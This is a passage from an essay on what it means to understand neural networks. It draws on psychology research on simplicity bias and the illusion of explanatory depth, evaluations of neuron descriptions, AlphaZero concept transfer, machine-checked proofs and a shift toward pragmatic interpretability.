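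y = 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

Bob's model is f₁ + f₂, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model has all five factors, but she always forgets the last one and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. If every factor is 10, the true value is 27. Bob predicts 20. Alice predicts 26 if she adds correctly, and an arithmetic error of 5 would still leave her closer than Bob. She understands the behaviour better than Bob does, even though she understands her model less well than he understands his.

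The example is convincing for five terms, but with millions, Alice might understand so little of her model that she would learn nothing from it. Crook and Kästner accept that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question. They have better evidence from research on short-term memory. Researchers trained recurrent networks with and without connections that changed temporarily with use. Both kinds could hold a memory despite distractions, but the networks with changeable connections coped better with damage, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. The researchers didn't have to understand every weight to make this comparison, which supports a hypothesis about how brains store memories.

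The tiny networks that Li and colleagues fitted to animals' choices were both accurate and easy to analyse, which is also evidence against a strict trade-off between the two. Chirimuuta's trade-off holds for the decoders she describes, but not for all models.

Her point about truth is harder to dismiss, though the decoder doesn't quite establish it. Researchers who use the simple rule know that its assumptions are false and know some of the conditions in which this does no harm. The rule and this knowledge together help them understand the motor cortex better. Someone who believed the rule was exactly true would understand the model just as well but the brain less well. Thompson makes a similar distinction in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* when she says that one may fully understand an incorrect theory.

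### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists have found that shortness is one of the things that makes people accept an explanation. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose sick aliens. Each alien had two symptoms, which could be explained either by one disease that caused both or by two other diseases that each caused one. In some of her four experiments, Lombrozo also told people how common each disease was.

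The longer explanation can easily be the more likely one. Suppose one alien in 100 has the single disease, while each of the other two diseases independently affects one in five. Then one alien in 25 has both of the others, which makes the pair four times as likely as the single disease. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose the pair. Those who chose the single disease when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common it was. People stopped preferring the single disease only when the information about probability was unambiguous.

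Preferring simple explanations is reasonable when nothing else distinguishes the candidates. But interpretability researchers seldom know how common different mechanisms are, and Lombrozo's subjects relied on simplicity most when they lacked this information. By Sun's measure, Gemma may add numbers in about five different ways, and a researcher who shared the subjects' preference would tend to stop after finding one.

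People also overestimate how much they understand. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments on how well people understand everyday devices and natural phenomena. In the first, 16 graduate students rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters, on a scale from one to seven. They then wrote out, step by step, how a few of these worked, and rated themselves again. Their second ratings were lower, because trying to write the explanations had shown them gaps in their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil found much less overconfidence when they asked about facts, procedures or the plots of films.

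One likely reason is that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Neural network researchers are in a similar position, since they can inspect every weight. People who try to explain something also tend to find patterns whether or not any exist. Khalifa and colleagues report that looking for explanations usually helps people discover useful regularities, but when the data contain none, it leads them to sort things wrongly and make worse predictions. They add that irrelevant details about the brain can make an explanation more persuasive to laypeople.

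Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists too treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. Carl Craver, whom Thompson quotes, warns that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". The feeling therefore can't serve as a check. Writing the explanation out is a better check, as Rozenblit and Keil's students discovered, and using it to predict something new is a stricter one. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes the range and precision of someone's predictions as a rough measure of how well they understand, though not the only one.

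### Predicting what a component will do

Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel applied this check to individual units of networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed people images that strongly activated a unit and images that hardly did, then asked which of two new images would activate the unit more. They collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image-recognition networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, even though the newer networks were much better at recognising images.

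Researchers usually test a written description of a language model's component by how well it predicts the component's activity on new text. OpenAI did this with GPT-4's descriptions of the units of GPT-2 XL. It also asked people to describe some of the units, and both sets of descriptions predicted activity poorly.

The way researchers score such predictions can hide a bad description. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 1,000 texts, and those 10 are all legal contracts. If researchers score a description by the share of those 10 texts it covers, "legal contracts" scores 100%, but so does "any text at all". If they score it by the share of all 1,000 texts it classifies correctly, the claim that the feature is never active scores 99%. Using the correlation between predicted and actual activity avoids both problems, because a description that predicts the same thing every time earns no credit.

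Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng tested for weaknesses of this kind in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). When they drastically changed the labels marking which inputs contain a concept, scores on many common metrics did not change. A high score on one of these metrics is therefore not evidence that anyone has understood the component.

A description can predict when a neuron is active without explaining what that activity does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions. They checked whether each neuron responded to everything its description covered and to nothing else, and found many errors. When they changed the neurons' activity, the network mostly did not behave as if the described concept had changed. Readers could learn something from these descriptions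 about when a neuron is active, but little about its part in the mechanism.

### Lessons for grandmasters

People can also learn something from a network that nobody has put into words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that human players lacked.

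Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that corresponded to a way of playing, and kept only ideas that were teachable and new. An idea counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, and as new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied the moves AlphaZero had chosen, and tried new positions that used the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

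Four players are too few to say how much of the gain came from the ideas and how much from practice. The study does show a way to test whether people have learned from an explanation, since the players had to find moves in positions they had not seen. It also fits Strevens's account, on which people can grasp something by learning to recognise it, without a definition. But a grandmaster who plays a move well may be unable to say why it works. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* holds that this is not enough for science, because scientists must be able to communicate what they understand. The players also learned only which moves AlphaZero plays, and nothing about how its parts produce them.

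### When only a machine can follow the explanation

Mathematicians have already had to decide what to think of proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether each whole number from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They proved that this is possible up to n = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes. A computer can check it, so there is no serious doubt about the result, but nobody can say why the limit is 7,824.

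A machine-checked bound on a large network's accuracy could be like this. People would understand the general theorem that makes the bound trustworthy, and would have good reason to rely on the bound, without understanding how the network works. De Regt and Dennis Dieks, whom Chirimuuta discusses, go further and say that a perfect oracle would not be a scientific theory, because nobody could see how it arrived at its predictions. A checked proof is better than an oracle because it comes with a reason to believe it, but it fails the same test of intelligibility.

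An explanation that people can't understand may still be a good one if the mechanism could not have been simpler. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, some networks have no compact description, and any complete explanation of them will be too long for a person to follow. Thompson argues that scientists should not reject a theory because they find it hard to follow. She quotes a comparison of a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer that reads zero whatever the temperature. She treats intelligibility as one consideration to weigh when looking for the true explanation, and adds that new tools and training can later make a difficult theory intelligible.

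If people can't read an explanation, they can learn from it only what someone thought to ask the machine. A proof that a network is accurate on a stated set of inputs doesn't identify which other inputs might cause errors. A person who understood the bracket circuit in a sparse transformer could tell that long lists would cause it to make errors, and then tested them. A machine could in principle make the same inference, but the people relying on it would then have to understand or trust that inference too.

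### When people can follow it and it is wrong

Many false explanations have been easy to understand. According to The Scientist's *Start Making Sense*, the theory that foul air causes disease gave people a sense of understanding, much as the germ theory does now. It was compact and covered many cases, since disease often did spread in places that smelled bad. Acting on it could also work, because removing filth removes some germs. But in the late 1840s, London's authorities tried to get rid of the smell by flushing the city's cesspools into the Thames, which many Londoners drank from. Cholera spreads through water, so the policy put more people at risk.

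The three-step account of the name circuit failed in a less harmful way. Anyone who understood the account could work out what it predicts when both names occur twice, so the error was easy to find once somebody tried such sentences. Even when an explanation is false, people who understand it have the advantage that they can see what follows from it and look for cases where it fails.

### Is usefulness enough?

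Some researchers have concluded that interpretability shouldn't aim directly at understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now prefers to start from a specific safety problem, choose a task that stands in for it, and measure whether a method helps with the task. It tries the simplest method first and a more elaborate one only if that fails.

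The team had moved in this direction because of its own results. Earlier in 2025 it had tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, did better than classifiers built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. The probe gave only a score, without the autoencoder's human-readable features, but the score was more reliable. Tasks like this also protect researchers from the overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil found, because researchers can check whether a method improves the result.

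Neuroscientists face a similar choice. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that networks which predict the brain's activity without compressing it don't help neuroscientists understand the brain, because they can't understand the networks either. The essay concedes that the public may be content with predictions that lead to treatments. The United States spends over $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts endowment, and scientists' enjoyment of understanding is presumably not why taxpayers give science so much more.

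Its main evidence that understanding still matters comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers made no sense and implied a different law of gravity for each subset of the data. According to The Transmitter, Newton's single law was barely more accurate than the old system of epicycles at predicting where planets would appear, but it also covered falling apples and the tides, while the transformer could not be used to plan a flight to the moon.

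This result is a stronger argument against judging a model by one narrow task than against judging it by usefulness. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer another task, which revealed that it had not learned Newton's law, and the Google DeepMind team could likewise try any method it tests on another task. But people have to think of the task first. Successful tests show only that a method works on similar problems, whereas someone who knows Newton's law can apply it to a rocket that nobody had in mind when Newton wrote it down.

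How much understanding matters depends on what people intend to do. In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, Gessell says that if he had to choose, he would rather have a model that predicts who will get dementia than one that explains why people get it. That choice is sensible for a patient who wants to plan ahead. But a researcher who wants to prevent dementia needs to know what to change, and a model can predict the disease accurately from signs that have no effect on it.
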